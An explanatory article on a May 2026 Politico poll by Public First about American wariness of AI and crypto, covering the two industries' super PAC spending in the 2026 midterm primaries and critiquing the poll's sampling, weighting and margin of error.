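# The May 2026 Politico poll on AI and crypto, and the industries' super PACs in the midterm elections

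## What is a super PAC, and why did the AI and crypto industries set them up?

On 3 May 2026 the American news outlet Politico published a poll on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, digital money such as Bitcoin that no central bank issues. The London research firm Public First conducted the poll, and more respondents were wary of the two technologies than at ease with them. At the time, political groups funded by both industries were spending tens of millions of dollars on the primaries for the 2026 congressional elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Neither the poll nor the spending is enough on its own to show whether distrust of an industry hurts the candidates it supports.

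Polls and primaries often produce a plurality, the largest share among several answers or candidates, which may be less than half. A poll figure also has a margin of error, a range around it that accounts only for chance in the selection of respondents.

### The midterms and their primaries

The elections of 3 November 2026 were midterms, held halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 in the Senate. President Trump's Republicans held both chambers beforehand. Both industries wanted legislation from Congress. Crypto companies wanted the CLARITY Act, a bill to put most digital tokens under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a lighter regulator than the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (Moore, 2026) reported that the bill had cleared the Senate Banking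 Committee 15 to 9 in May 2026 and still needed a vote of the full Senate. OpenAI, Meta and other large AI companies wanted a federal law that would override state laws on AI, which is known as preemption.

Each party's voters choose their candidate in a primary, held before the general election. Many voters in a general election decide by party, but the candidates in a primary usually all belong to the same party, and many voters know little else about them. Turnout is also much lower, and most states nominate whoever wins the most votes, even without a majority, so a quarter of the vote can be enough in a crowded field. Advertising can therefore have more influence in a primary than in a general election, where most voters have already decided and both parties are already buying airtime.

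Primaries matter even more in a safe seat, one that a party is almost certain to win, because whoever wins that party's primary will probably sit in Congress. A donor who wants a friendly member can therefore help decide who holds the seat months before November, in a primary where relatively few people vote.

### What the law allows

An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can give money directly to candidates, but it can accept at most $5,000 a year from an individual and give at most $5,000 to a candidate per election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). Two court rulings in 2010 created a separate way to put much more money into elections.

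The Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* on 21 January 2010. A nonprofit corporation had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to show it on cable television just before the 2008 presidential primaries, when federal law barred corporations from paying for campaign advertising. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* explains that five of the nine justices struck down the whole ban, rather than ruling only on the film, and so allowed corporations and unions to pay for independent expenditures from their own funds. These expenditures urge a vote for or against a named candidate and are made without coordinating with any campaign. The majority reasoned that such spending does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", according to a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. Corporations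 still may not give directly to candidates.

Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the cap on what individuals could give to SpeechNow.org, a group that wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a contribution to a group that does nothing else. According to the FEC's account of the case, they upheld the requirement to register and report because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate. The ruling led to super PACs, which may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. Only a few sources are barred, including foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

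Everything in this reasoning hangs on independence, so the law has to say when an advertisement stops being independent. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets a test in three parts, and an advertisement must meet all of them to count as coordinated. Someone other than the campaign or its party must pay for it. Its content must be electoral; naming a House candidate to voters in the candidate's own district within 90 days of the vote is enough. And there must have been contact of a certain kind: the campaign asked for the advertisement, say, or took a material part in decisions about it, or discussed its plans with the people paying. An advertisement that meets the test becomes a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. Yet a super PAC may freely use what a candidate has put on a public website or said in a speech, so its staff can often work out what a campaign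 wants without a phone call. (In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports. That case was about parties and not super PACs.)

Super PACs must disclose their spending on advertisements sooner than their donors. In an election year they report all receipts and spending monthly or quarterly, and quarterly filers add a report 12 days before any primary in which they are active, according to Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026). For advertisements, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race up to the 20th day before an election must also report it within 48 hours, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to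 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. These faster reports give the amount, the candidate and whether the spending supports or opposes the candidate, but they do not list donors. A donation made to a super PAC in the last week before a primary will therefore usually become public only after the vote.

The FEC also could not punish breaches at any point in the 2026 campaign, because it needs four commissioners to act and lost that quorum on 1 May 2025. Its staff kept reviewing reports and taking complaints but could not resolve enforcement cases, according to the FEC's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026). Only two commissioners remained by October 2026, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Figures for super PAC spending still come from sworn filings, but compliance with the ban on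 coordination depended largely on how cautious campaigns and super PACs chose to be.

Nonprofits can also obscure where a super PAC's money comes from. A "social welfare" organisation, or 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, may do some political spending and need not name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit, but the people or companies that funded the nonprofit can remain undisclosed. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, gives the example of the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a crypto nonprofit that shares a spokesman with the industry's main super PAC. The broadcaster CNBC has identified the crypto exchange Coinbase as one of the foundation's backers, but the others are not publicly known.

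### Fairshake's campaign of 2024

Many industries had used super PACs before crypto did. Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC network, stood out for the size of its fund and how methodically it spent the money.

Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. It spent more than $133 million in the 2024 elections, which Moore calls a record for an industry group. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, supported Republicans and another, Protect Progress, supported Democrats, so the industry could have allies in office whichever party won. In Michigan, the network spent over $10 million supporting the Democrat Elissa Slotkin for the Senate, although her Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had by then dropped his earlier hostility to Bitcoin.

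Duong (2026), a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, counts 71 congressional races in which Fairshake spent money in 2024. The network typically spent in the primary of whichever party was likely to win the seat, and often on candidates who were already ahead. This would give it a strong record even if its advertising changed no votes, so the most quoted fact about the campaign, that crypto won nearly every race it entered (The Nation, 2025), is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. White suspects that Fairshake chose likely winners deliberately, pointing out that it largely stayed out of the Massachusetts Senate race, where a strongly pro-crypto Republican stood little chance against Elizabeth Warren and a defeat would have hurt Fairshake's reputation for power.

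The super PAC also attacked a handful of critics. It spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California, in the state's Senate primary, which she lost. Neither its supportive ads nor its attack ads mentioned crypto. They used whatever might move voters in that race, and few voters were choosing a senator based on crypto regulation. Voters who distrust crypto can't hold its support against a candidate unless they know that crypto paid for the ad, and they can't learn that from the name "Defend American Jobs" at the end of it.

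The biggest target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. In May 2024, the House passed a crypto bill with the votes of 71 Democrats and nearly all Republicans. Current Affairs' *How Crypto Bought Washington* recounts that Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, blocked it there. Moore reports that Fairshake spent $40.1 million to replace Brown with the Republican Bernie Moreno, who won. That was about 30% of the network's spending that year. The other 70 races got an average of roughly $1.3 million each.

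It is hard to say how much the crypto money contributed to Brown's loss. Donald Trump carried Ohio on the same day by about 11 points, while Brown lost by fewer than four. With Trump winning the state by that much, Brown might have lost even without the crypto money, but the money might also have made the difference in a race that close. Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026.

The uncertainty hardly mattered for Fairshake's purposes, because members of Congress were also watching the campaign. Suppose a representative is undecided on a crypto bill. Few constituents are following it, so a vote against the industry earns little credit at home. That vote also brings a chance, perhaps small, of several million dollars in hostile advertising at the next primary, on a subject unrelated to crypto. For a politician who wants to keep the seat, even a small chance of that can outweigh the credit.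 This holds even if the representative doubts that Fairshake beat Brown, as long as they believe it might try the same thing again.

This kind of deterrence is cheap. No lawmaker can be sure of not being a target, so the same reserve of money can worry many of them at once, and the group spends it only if it decides to carry out the threat. At the end of March 2026, Fairshake and its affiliates held $170.4 million, enough to pay for 17 campaigns the size of the one against Porter.

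It is much harder to show that the threat has changed votes than to show that it could. The 71 House Democrats voted for the crypto bill after Porter's defeat but before Fairshake's advertising in Ohio. Some may have feared a defeat like Porter's, while others may have hoped for support or thought the bill was good. It is impossible to tell these motives apart from the roll call alone.

### AI donors take up the model

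In mid-2025 a large budget bill included a provision that would have stopped states from passing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the idea. In August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, which is now the largest AI super PAC network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the network had $100 million behind it. Its aims were light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws.

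Leading the Future deliberately resembled Fairshake. Andreessen Horowitz was a main donor to both, and Josh Vlasto, one of the two people running Leading the Future, was also Fairshake's spokesman. The network planned super PACs to support or oppose candidates in primaries and general elections, and nonprofits to rate lawmakers on scorecards, according to the launch announcement reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). It later added an affiliate for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. By October it also had a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, to advertise for the industry's legislative agenda, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Like the crypto groups, the AI super PACs have mostly run advertisements about subjects other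 than their own industry.

The investor Ron Conway's donations show how attractive the model had become. Conway, a major Democratic donor, had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in a furious email in 2024. The group had just bought $12 million of advertising for Brown's opponent, shortly before Conway was due to meet the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, about crypto legislation. A year later, Conway helped fund Leading the Future, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025).

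AI companies disagree about regulation. The Public First Action network (unrelated to the pollster Public First) has large support from the AI developer Anthropic and backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. As a result, AI money was spent on both sides in some of the 2026 primaries.

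## What did the Politico poll ask, and what did it find?

Public First surveyed 2,035 American adults between 11 and 14 April 2026. The margin of error for the whole sample was ±2.2 percentage points, according to *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* by BeInCrypto, a crypto news site.

Five Politico reporters wrote up the results. Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*, described "broad public skepticism about crypto and AI" and saw a possible conflict for candidates who were benefiting from the two industries' money. Their article also circulated as Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). These were its main results for all adults:

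| Subject of the question | Answers | Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | 44% said AI was developing too quickly | No |
| Risks and benefits of AI | 43% said the risks outweighed the benefits | No |
| AI and jobs | Nearly half said AI would probably eliminate more jobs than it created | No |
| Regulation of AI | Two-thirds wanted lawmakers to impose strict regulations or set broad principles | Yes, for the two answers together |
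| Investing in crypto | 45% said it was not worth the risk, even if returns could be high | No |
| Buying or trading crypto | More than half never had and would not consider it | Yes |
| Banks and crypto platforms | Nearly half trusted a traditional bank more with their money; 17% said the opposite | No |
| Influence of special interest groups | Too much 41%, the right amount 23%, too little 12% | No |
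| Biggest spender in the midterms | 29% named oil and natural gas groups, which is wrong | No |
| Groups respondents had heard of | National Rifle Association 48%, Planned Parenthood Action Fund 36%, Leading the Future 9%, Fairshake 3% | No |

### Views of AI

Democrats and Republicans were about equally wary of the pace of AI. Among people who voted in 2024, 49% of Kamala Harris's voters and 46% of Trump's said it was developing too quickly. Both figures are above the 44% for all adults, so adults who voted for neither candidate must have been less likely to say so. If Harris and Trump voters each made up, say, 30% of the sample, the share among everyone else would have been about 39%. The national figure therefore slightly understates voters' wariness. A super PAC that works in both parties' primaries also can't expect one party's voters to be much friendlier than the other's, at least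 on this question.

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still use it and want more of it, so the question on risks and benefits is a better measure of what people think of the technology itself. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), published the same month, reported that Trump's voters divided evenly on that question, with 42% saying the benefits outweighed the risks, 42% saying the reverse and 16% saying they did not know.

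In the article's breakdown of Trump voters, 51% of those outside his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of those in the movement. Some AI industry leaders have encouraged that expectation, and respondents who feared for jobs in April may have believed them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that he expected AI to eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in February 2026 that most white-collar work could be automated by mid-2027.

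The result on regulation looks like the worst one for the industry, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four chose one of the two answers in favour of government action. One answer was strict regulation, and the other was for the government to set broad principles and let companies work out the rest, which is not far from the light national rulebook that Leading the Future wants. Few of these voters want no rules at all, but the combined figure doesn't measure how many would object to rules written by the industry.

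Leading the Future could find some comfort in the answers about who should set the rules. Politico reports that 59% of Trump's voters preferred the federal government and 24% the states. Harris's voters leaned the same way, by 51% to 27%. The voters who preferred the federal government may not all support preemption, because a person can want Congress to write the rules and still object to blocking state laws before it does. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, took roughly this position in 2025, when she helped defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws. She argued that states had to be free to protect people "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation". The poll question could not separate people who agreed with Blackburn from people who would have supported the ban.

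### Views of crypto

The question mentioned that investing in crypto could bring high returns, but 45% still said it was not worth the risk. This was the most common answer among both Harris's and Trump's voters. However, the answer concerns what people would do with their own savings, and many people who would never buy Bitcoin have no view on the bill that the industry wants from Congress.

The comparison with banks has a similar weakness. The federal government insures deposits at American banks, up to a limit, but not what customers keep on a crypto exchange, so a respondent could trust a bank more without disliking crypto companies. Politico writes that 17% "say the opposite", which presumably means they trusted a crypto platform more. If so, roughly a third of respondents gave neither answer.

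A later Politico Poll, also by Public First, asked how much crypto matters when people vote. BeInCrypto's *Only 4% of US Voters Care About Crypto at the Ballot Box* reports that 4% of Americans would weigh a candidate's position on it. Among the 19% who had traded digital assets, only 7% said that a candidate's position would sway their vote. Asked what Congress should prioritise, 49% chose housing affordability, 36% protection against consumer fraud and 18% rules for cryptocurrency. Asked whether the government should help make crypto a mainstream financial asset, 27% were in favour, 31% were against and 42% were neutral or undecided.

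These figures weaken the industry's claim that crypto owners are a voting bloc that politicians should court. They equally weaken the hope that voters will punish the industry's allies, because a bloc of committed opponents would have been counted in the 4% too. But the question was about a candidate's own position on crypto, and voters who do not care about that might still care that a crypto company paid for millions of dollars of advertising for the candidate.

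### Money and the groups that spend it

The question about special interest groups did not single out AI or crypto. More than three times as many people said these groups had too much influence as said they had too little, and about a quarter gave none of the three answers in the table. Politico suggests that some of the resistance to the AI and crypto groups may come from this wider dissatisfaction. If so, voters who dislike outside money in general have the same reason to resent both the companies that want light regulation and the Public First Action network, even though the network wants the stronger safeguards that many respondents favoured.

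Few respondents knew who was spending the money. Asked to name the biggest spenders in the midterms, they chose oil and gas groups more often than AI and tech groups or crypto groups. That was a reasonable guess, since oil companies have been known for their political spending for far longer. But by the time of the article, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and Fairshake had spent $28 million in the primaries.

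Few respondents recognised the names of these groups. Nine per cent had heard of Leading the Future and 3% had heard of Fairshake. In a sample of this size, 3% is about 60 people, and some of them may have been mistaken, since a few people in most surveys claim to know a name that they don't. The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, and the Planned Parenthood Action Fund, which campaigns for abortion rights, were far better known. Many voters can infer something about a candidate's views when one of those two groups supports the candidate, but almost none could do so from the name "Fairshake".

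### The hypothetical candidates

Public First also asked people to choose between imaginary candidates backed by different groups. According to Politico, respondents were "much less likely" to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser regulation of AI than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies. They were also more likely to support a group that wanted policies to protect the environment and prevent climate change.

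This comes closer than anything else in the poll to showing whether an industry's support can hurt a candidate, but it still falls short. The poll told respondents who was behind each candidate and what the backers wanted, which voters seldom learn from a super PAC's advertisements. The choice also mixed respondents' views on regulation with their views on outside money. Someone who wants stricter rules has good reason to prefer the candidate whose backers want them, because that candidate will probably vote that way, even if they don't mind an outside group paying.

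The wording may also have widened the gap. One group wanted looser rules on AI, while the other wanted stricter rules on "AI and tech companies". People who are angry at social media companies but have no strong feelings about AI therefore had an extra reason to choose the stricter side. A comparison with a candidate who had no outside backer would have shown more clearly whether the industry's support itself hurt a candidate. Without one, the result mainly confirms what the question on regulation had already suggested, that light regulation is not popular when stated openly.

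### Pluralities and "most Americans"

Politico wrote that "many Americans" were uneasy and called 45% and 44% pluralities. Some outlets that repeated the story overstated the findings. MEXC, a crypto exchange that also publishes news, wrote that "the overwhelming majority of Americans continue to distrust both sectors entirely". Its next paragraph gave the figures of 45% and 44%, which fall short of a majority even with the margin of error added. MEXC also reworded the question, changing AI "developing too quickly" to AI advancing at "a dangerously unchecked pace".

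Only a few of the results were majorities. Two-thirds of adults wanted some government role in regulating AI, counting both those who favored strict rules and those who favored broad principles, and more than half had ruled out buying or trading crypto. The largest majorities were the 91% who did not say they had heard of Leading the Future and the 97% who did not say so of Fairshake.

The 41% who said that special interests had too much influence were a plurality of all respondents, but a majority (54%) of the 76% who chose one of the three reported answers. A writer who leaves out the other 24% without saying so can therefore turn a plurality into "most". But those people are also part of the electorate, and someone with no opinion on special interests in April is unlikely to vote against them in November.

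Politico went a little too far when it wrote that Americans had been "slow to embrace either technology". The trading question supports this claim for crypto. But the AI results Politico reported were about opinions, and plenty of people use a chatbot every week while worrying about where the technology is going.

The pluralities still matter. In a crowded primary, 44% of the voters would be more than enough to decide the result if they all acted on their unease about AI, but the poll can't show how many of them would.

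### How politicians and the industry read the results

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut who wants more regulation of AI, thought the poll showed how Democrats should respond to the industries' super PACs. "Democrats' best approach is to make their spending an issue," he told Politico. He said people did not want AI companies to "run them over" and did not trust crypto. His plan makes sense given how few people recognised the super PACs.

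Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio who lost to Sherrod Brown in the 2018 Senate race, made a similar point. He thought that many people do not judge the money until they realise where it comes from, but that support from crypto would "always" be a problem for a candidate once they did. He based this on his conversations in Ohio, where most people he talks to say they are not comfortable with crypto. The crypto industry's candidate won in Ohio in 2024, but the industry's advertisements there never mentioned crypto, so that result is little evidence against Renacci's view. He also called the spending "just the latest version of outside money".

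Jason Thielman, a former head of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, thought the crypto groups were trying to stay bipartisan and find politicians to champion their cause. He admitted that public opinion on AI was "somewhat mixed" and urged the industry to spend heavily on educating voters and policymakers, above all about the threat to national security if another country gets ahead. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argued for a national framework, saying it would stop conflicting state laws from harming America's chances in a race against China. Fairshake declined to comment.

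Murphy and Thielman agree that voters know little about all this, and each expects his own side to gain as they learn more. The poll partly tests Thielman's expectation, because it put the argument about China to respondents directly. They had to choose between making sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China then develops it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Politico reports that 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters chose safety. MAGA voters, the president's most loyal supporters, split 42% to 42%, even though the White House was constantly making the China argument, the industry's favourite. A long advertising campaign might do better than one survey question, but it would start with a majority of non-MAGA Trump voters on the other side.

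Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, interpreted these answers as a wish for moderation. He said Republican voters were not persuaded that no regulation was best, but "they don't actually want to shut the whole thing down".

Loyalty to the president may also explain part of the pattern, because some MAGA voters were probably answering based on their opinion of Trump. Asked whether the administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead in AI, 55% of MAGA voters said yes, compared with 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters. MAGA voters were also more willing than other Trump voters to give up safeguards for speed. If they had been judging only the AI race, their satisfaction should have made them less willing.

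## How much weight can the poll's figures bear?

Public First ran the survey online and weighted the answers by age, race, gender, geography and education. Weighting corrects for differences between the make-up of the sample and that of the population. *How our surveys work*, a guide by the magazine The Argument to its own polling, gives the example of a sample that is 59% female when women are 54% of the electorate. The pollster would count each woman as about 0.92 of a person and each man as about 1.12. Adjusting for several characteristics at once can give a few people far more influence than that. In 2016 the USC/Daybreak tracking poll sometimes gave one participant 30 times the average weight, which greatly inflated Donald Trump's support among black voters. Many pollsters cap their weights to prevent such distortions.

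Weighting corrects only the imbalances that a pollster measures and chooses to adjust for. A sample can have the right number of graduates and still have too many graduates who enjoy new technology. Public First's list of weighting variables also leaves out income, party and past vote. *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave* (Morris, 2026) included all three. The omission probably had little effect on the AI results. Harris's and Trump's voters differed by only 3 points on the pace of AI, so a sample with 5 points too many Harris voters and 5 too few Trump voters would have shifted the national figure by less than a fifth of a point. Leaving out income may matter little too, since The Argument's results changed by less than 1% on average when it stopped weighting by income in November 2025.

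### People who sign up for surveys

The larger doubt is about who took the survey. For a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2022). An opt-in online panel, by contrast, consists of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster YouGov, for example, recruits its members through advertising and partnerships with websites, according to the Reuters Institute.

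Public First's respondents probably came from opt-in panels. Pollsters who pay for random recruitment usually advertise it, but *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026), the firm's notice of a British survey for Politico, mentions only an "anonymous online survey" and the weights.

Nobody knows what chance a given American had of joining such a panel, and some had none. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department, cites Pew Research Center figures that 5% of adults never use the internet and 20% have no broadband at home. OPRE adds that these people are probably a small proportion of everyone who would never join a panel. Those who do join are comfortable enough online to fill in questionnaires there, so they may be friendlier to technology than other people of the same age and education. In that case the poll would understate the country's wariness of AI, though this is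 a guess.

Most research finds that random samples are more accurate than opt-in ones. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared several kinds of survey on 50 measures of 40 benchmark variables, characteristics whose true values researchers know from other records. Random samples were the most accurate, whether people answered by telephone or online, and opt-in panels were the least accurate. The problem is therefore how opt-in panels recruit people, not their use of the internet. Langer (2026), an American pollster, told AAPOR's conference in May that opt-in samples "do not perform as well", and cited several more studies. Opt-in polls do sometimes beat random ones, but according to slides published by APPAM (2026), an association of public policy researchers, an occasional success does not predict accuracy on other questions.

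The poll can still be useful. Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels* reports that an AAPOR task force critical of opt-in panels still accepted that they can be "an appropriate choice", because not all research needs precise estimates. Whether distrust of an industry loses its candidates votes does not depend on whether 41% or 47% of adults think AI is moving too quickly. It would matter if the panel alone had produced the wariness, but that is unlikely. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which recruits its panel at random, found in October 2026 that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

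### Where the 2.2 points come from

The stated margin of error matches a textbook formula:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,035) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The 0.25 is 50% multiplied by 50%, the split at which random sampling error is largest. The 1.96 sets the width of the range so that it would contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. The formula assumes a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, but a weighted survey of volunteers meets neither condition.

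Unequal weights make a result less precise because more of it depends on fewer people. Pollsters call this loss the design effect. Marquette Law School (2024), which runs a national poll from a randomly recruited panel, publishes the calculation:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Here n is the number of respondents and w is each person's weight. If everyone has the same weight, the design effect is 1. If half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5, the design effect is 1.25. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

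With a design effect of 1.5, the Politico Poll's margin of error would be about 2.7 points, and its 2,035 respondents would be about as precise as a sample of 1,360 equally weighted ones. The 1.5 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. The Argument had a design effect of 1.2 in its first survey, gives 1.36 for a New York Times poll, and says many practitioners try to stay under 2.0. At 2.0, the Politico Poll's margin would be 3.1 points.

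Two surveys from the same month show how much the stated margin of error depends on the formula. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,748 adult citizens, also drawn from an opt-in panel, from 10 to 13 April, and the AP-NORC Center (2026) polled 2,596 adults from 16 to 20 April. Both stated margins well above those the simple formula gives. HarrisX (2026) polled 2,010 adults by telephone and through online panels and stated the same 2.2-point margin as Public First.

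| Poll | Respondents | Simple formula | Stated margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico Poll, April 2026 | 2,035 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 |
| HarrisX, May–June 2026 | 2,010 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 |
| The Economist/YouGov, April 2026 | 1,748 | ±2.3 | ±3.1 | about 1.75 |
| AP-NORC Center, April 2026 | 2,596 | ±1.9 | ±2.6 | about 1.8 |
| Marquette Law School, December 2024 | 1,063 | ±3.0 | ±3.6 | 1.4 |

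The Politico Poll's stated margin of error is smaller than AP-NORC's, even though AP-NORC's poll had 561 more respondents and recruited them at random, because AP-NORC allowed for more sources of chance error. Public First's margin is based on a design effect of exactly 1.0, which is impossible for a poll with unequal weights, so the margin is too small even on its own terms. Many other pollsters calculate their margins the same way.

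Survey researchers also disagree about whether an opt-in poll should report a margin of error. The *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, published in 2010, called the practice "misleading", in a passage that Langer quoted to the association again this year. Yet guidance from AAPOR (2016) listed four common ways to state the precision of such a poll, including the simple formula. NORC (2025) still finds "no statistically agreed upon approach". Some pollsters have changed the label. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), for example, gives a "credibility interval", which it compares to a margin of error.

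It is safest to treat the Politico poll's 2.7-point margin of error as a minimum. The margin is roughly how far a result might move if Public First repeated the survey with new respondents from the same panels. If panel members as a group differ from the country, the same error would recur in every repeat, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

### Which results could be chance?

The share who said AI was developing too quickly, 44%, stays below half on any reasonable assumption. The margin of error of 2.7 points gives a range of 41.3% to 46.7%, and the design effect would have to exceed 7 for the range to reach 50%.

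Politico's vaguer descriptions are harder to assess. It wrote that "nearly half" of respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and that "more than half" had ruled out crypto. If those figures were 48% and 52%, for example, chance alone could have put either on the wrong side of 50%.

In the poll, 43% said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 33% said the opposite. The gap between two answers has a wider margin of error than either answer alone, because a respondent who switches from one to the other lowers the first figure and raises the second. The margin on this gap is about 3.8 points by the simple formula and 4.6 with a design effect of 1.5, and the 10-point lead is well above both. The two answers could be equally common in the country only if the panel had put about one respondent in twenty on the wrong side. That could happen with an opt-in panel, but the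 bias would have to be sizeable and in the opposite direction to the one its recruitment suggests.

The poll's comparisons between groups are much weaker. Politico reported 49% for Harris's voters and 46% for Trump's on the pace of AI, but not the size of either group. In Marquette's weighted sample from December 2024, about 36% of adults recalled voting for Trump and nearly as many for Harris. If the Politico sample had the same shares, each group would have around 730 people, and the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 5 points before adjusting for weighting. So Harris's voters could be as much as 8 points more wary than Trump's, or 2 points less wary. The poll is good evidence that neither side is relaxed about AI, but it doesn't show that Democrats worry more. AP-NORC's party groups are larger, with 1,198 Democrats and 882 Republicans, but their margins are 3.8 and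 4.3 points, so that poll could not have settled a 3-point gap either.

If Trump's voters split evenly between those inside and outside the MAGA movement, each group had about 365 people. The gap between them on jobs, 51% to 42%, has a margin of error of about 7 points, or nearly 9 with a design effect of 1.5, so it is barely statistically significant. The share of non-MAGA Trump voters who put AI safety ahead of beating China, 54%, has a margin of error of at least 5 points, so it may not be a majority. That weakens the case that most of these voters start out opposed to the industry's argument about China.

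### Wording and false recognition

Chance is often not the main source of error. Marquette's statement also lists question wording, self-selection and inaccurate answers as sources of error. AP-NORC's 64% is 20 points above Public First's 44%, far more than chance in either sample could explain. The polls were six months apart and used different wording and panels, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from a change of opinion.

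The two-thirds figure for regulating AI combines two answers, strict regulations and broad principles, and Politico did not give their shares separately. If each answer drew about 33%, it would be equally accurate to report that two-thirds of Americans did not choose strict regulation. Which description is fairer depends on whether people who chose "broad principles" had more in common with those who wanted strict rules or with those who wanted none.

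The recognition figures are probably too high, because some respondents may have only thought they knew the names, and "Leading the Future" could be the slogan of almost anything. The margins of error from the simple formula, 0.7 points for the 3% who had heard of Fairshake and 1.2 points for the 9% who had heard of Leading the Future, don't account for this. Pollsters try to remove careless respondents. Marquette, for example, dropped 20 of its 1,083 completed interviews, about 2%, because people had failed a trap question or finished a 14-minute survey in under four minutes. If another 2% of a sample passed such checks and claimed to know every group on the list, real recognition would be about 1% for Fairshake and 7% for Leading the Future. Including an invented group on the list would have measured this error directly. Overstated recognition would strengthen the finding, since even fewer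 people would have known who was paying for the advertisements.

### Adults are not primary voters

Public First surveyed adults, many of whom do not vote. If its sample had the same mix of voters and non-voters as Marquette's, only about 35% of those who voted for neither Trump nor Harris said AI was moving too quickly. Assuming instead that each candidate's voters made up 30% of the sample gives 39%. Non-voters are also hard to recruit. They made up 15% of Marquette's respondents before weighting, compared with 28% of the population, even though Marquette used a random panel. A poll that has too few non-voters and does not weight by past vote will overstate how many adults are wary of AI. This matters less for elections, because most of the people missing from the sample would not vote.

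Likely voters also follow politics far more closely than other adults. Marquette Law School (2026) found in a July 2026 poll that 62% of likely voters followed politics most of the time, compared with 20% of other adults. Recognition of the super PACs is therefore probably higher among likely voters than in the Politico figures, but there is a limit to how much higher it could be. Likely voters were about 53% of Marquette's sample. At that share, even if every adult who had heard of Leading the Future was a likely voter, only about 17% of likely voters would have heard of it. On the same assumption, under 6% would have heard of Fairshake.

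Primary voters are an even smaller and more partisan group, and each House primary is decided within a single district. A sample of 2,035 has fewer than five people for each of the 435 House districts, and perhaps one of those five votes in primaries. The poll can describe national opinion at the time the super PACs were spending, but not how Democrats in one Illinois district felt about AI, or whether local voters had seen so many advertisements that they had begun to ask who was behind them.

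### Who is Public First?

Public First is a consultancy as well as a pollster. It calls itself Politico's "official research partner" on its website and says it polls for Politico monthly in the United States and quarterly across five countries. Rachel Wolf and James Frayne founded the firm, and the consultancy group Stonehaven Global Holdings agreed to buy it in May 2025. Bater (2025) reported in *Public First joins Stonehaven Group to bolster international economics and policy expansion* that Wolf, who stayed on as chief executive, said the deal would help clients "campaign to change policy".

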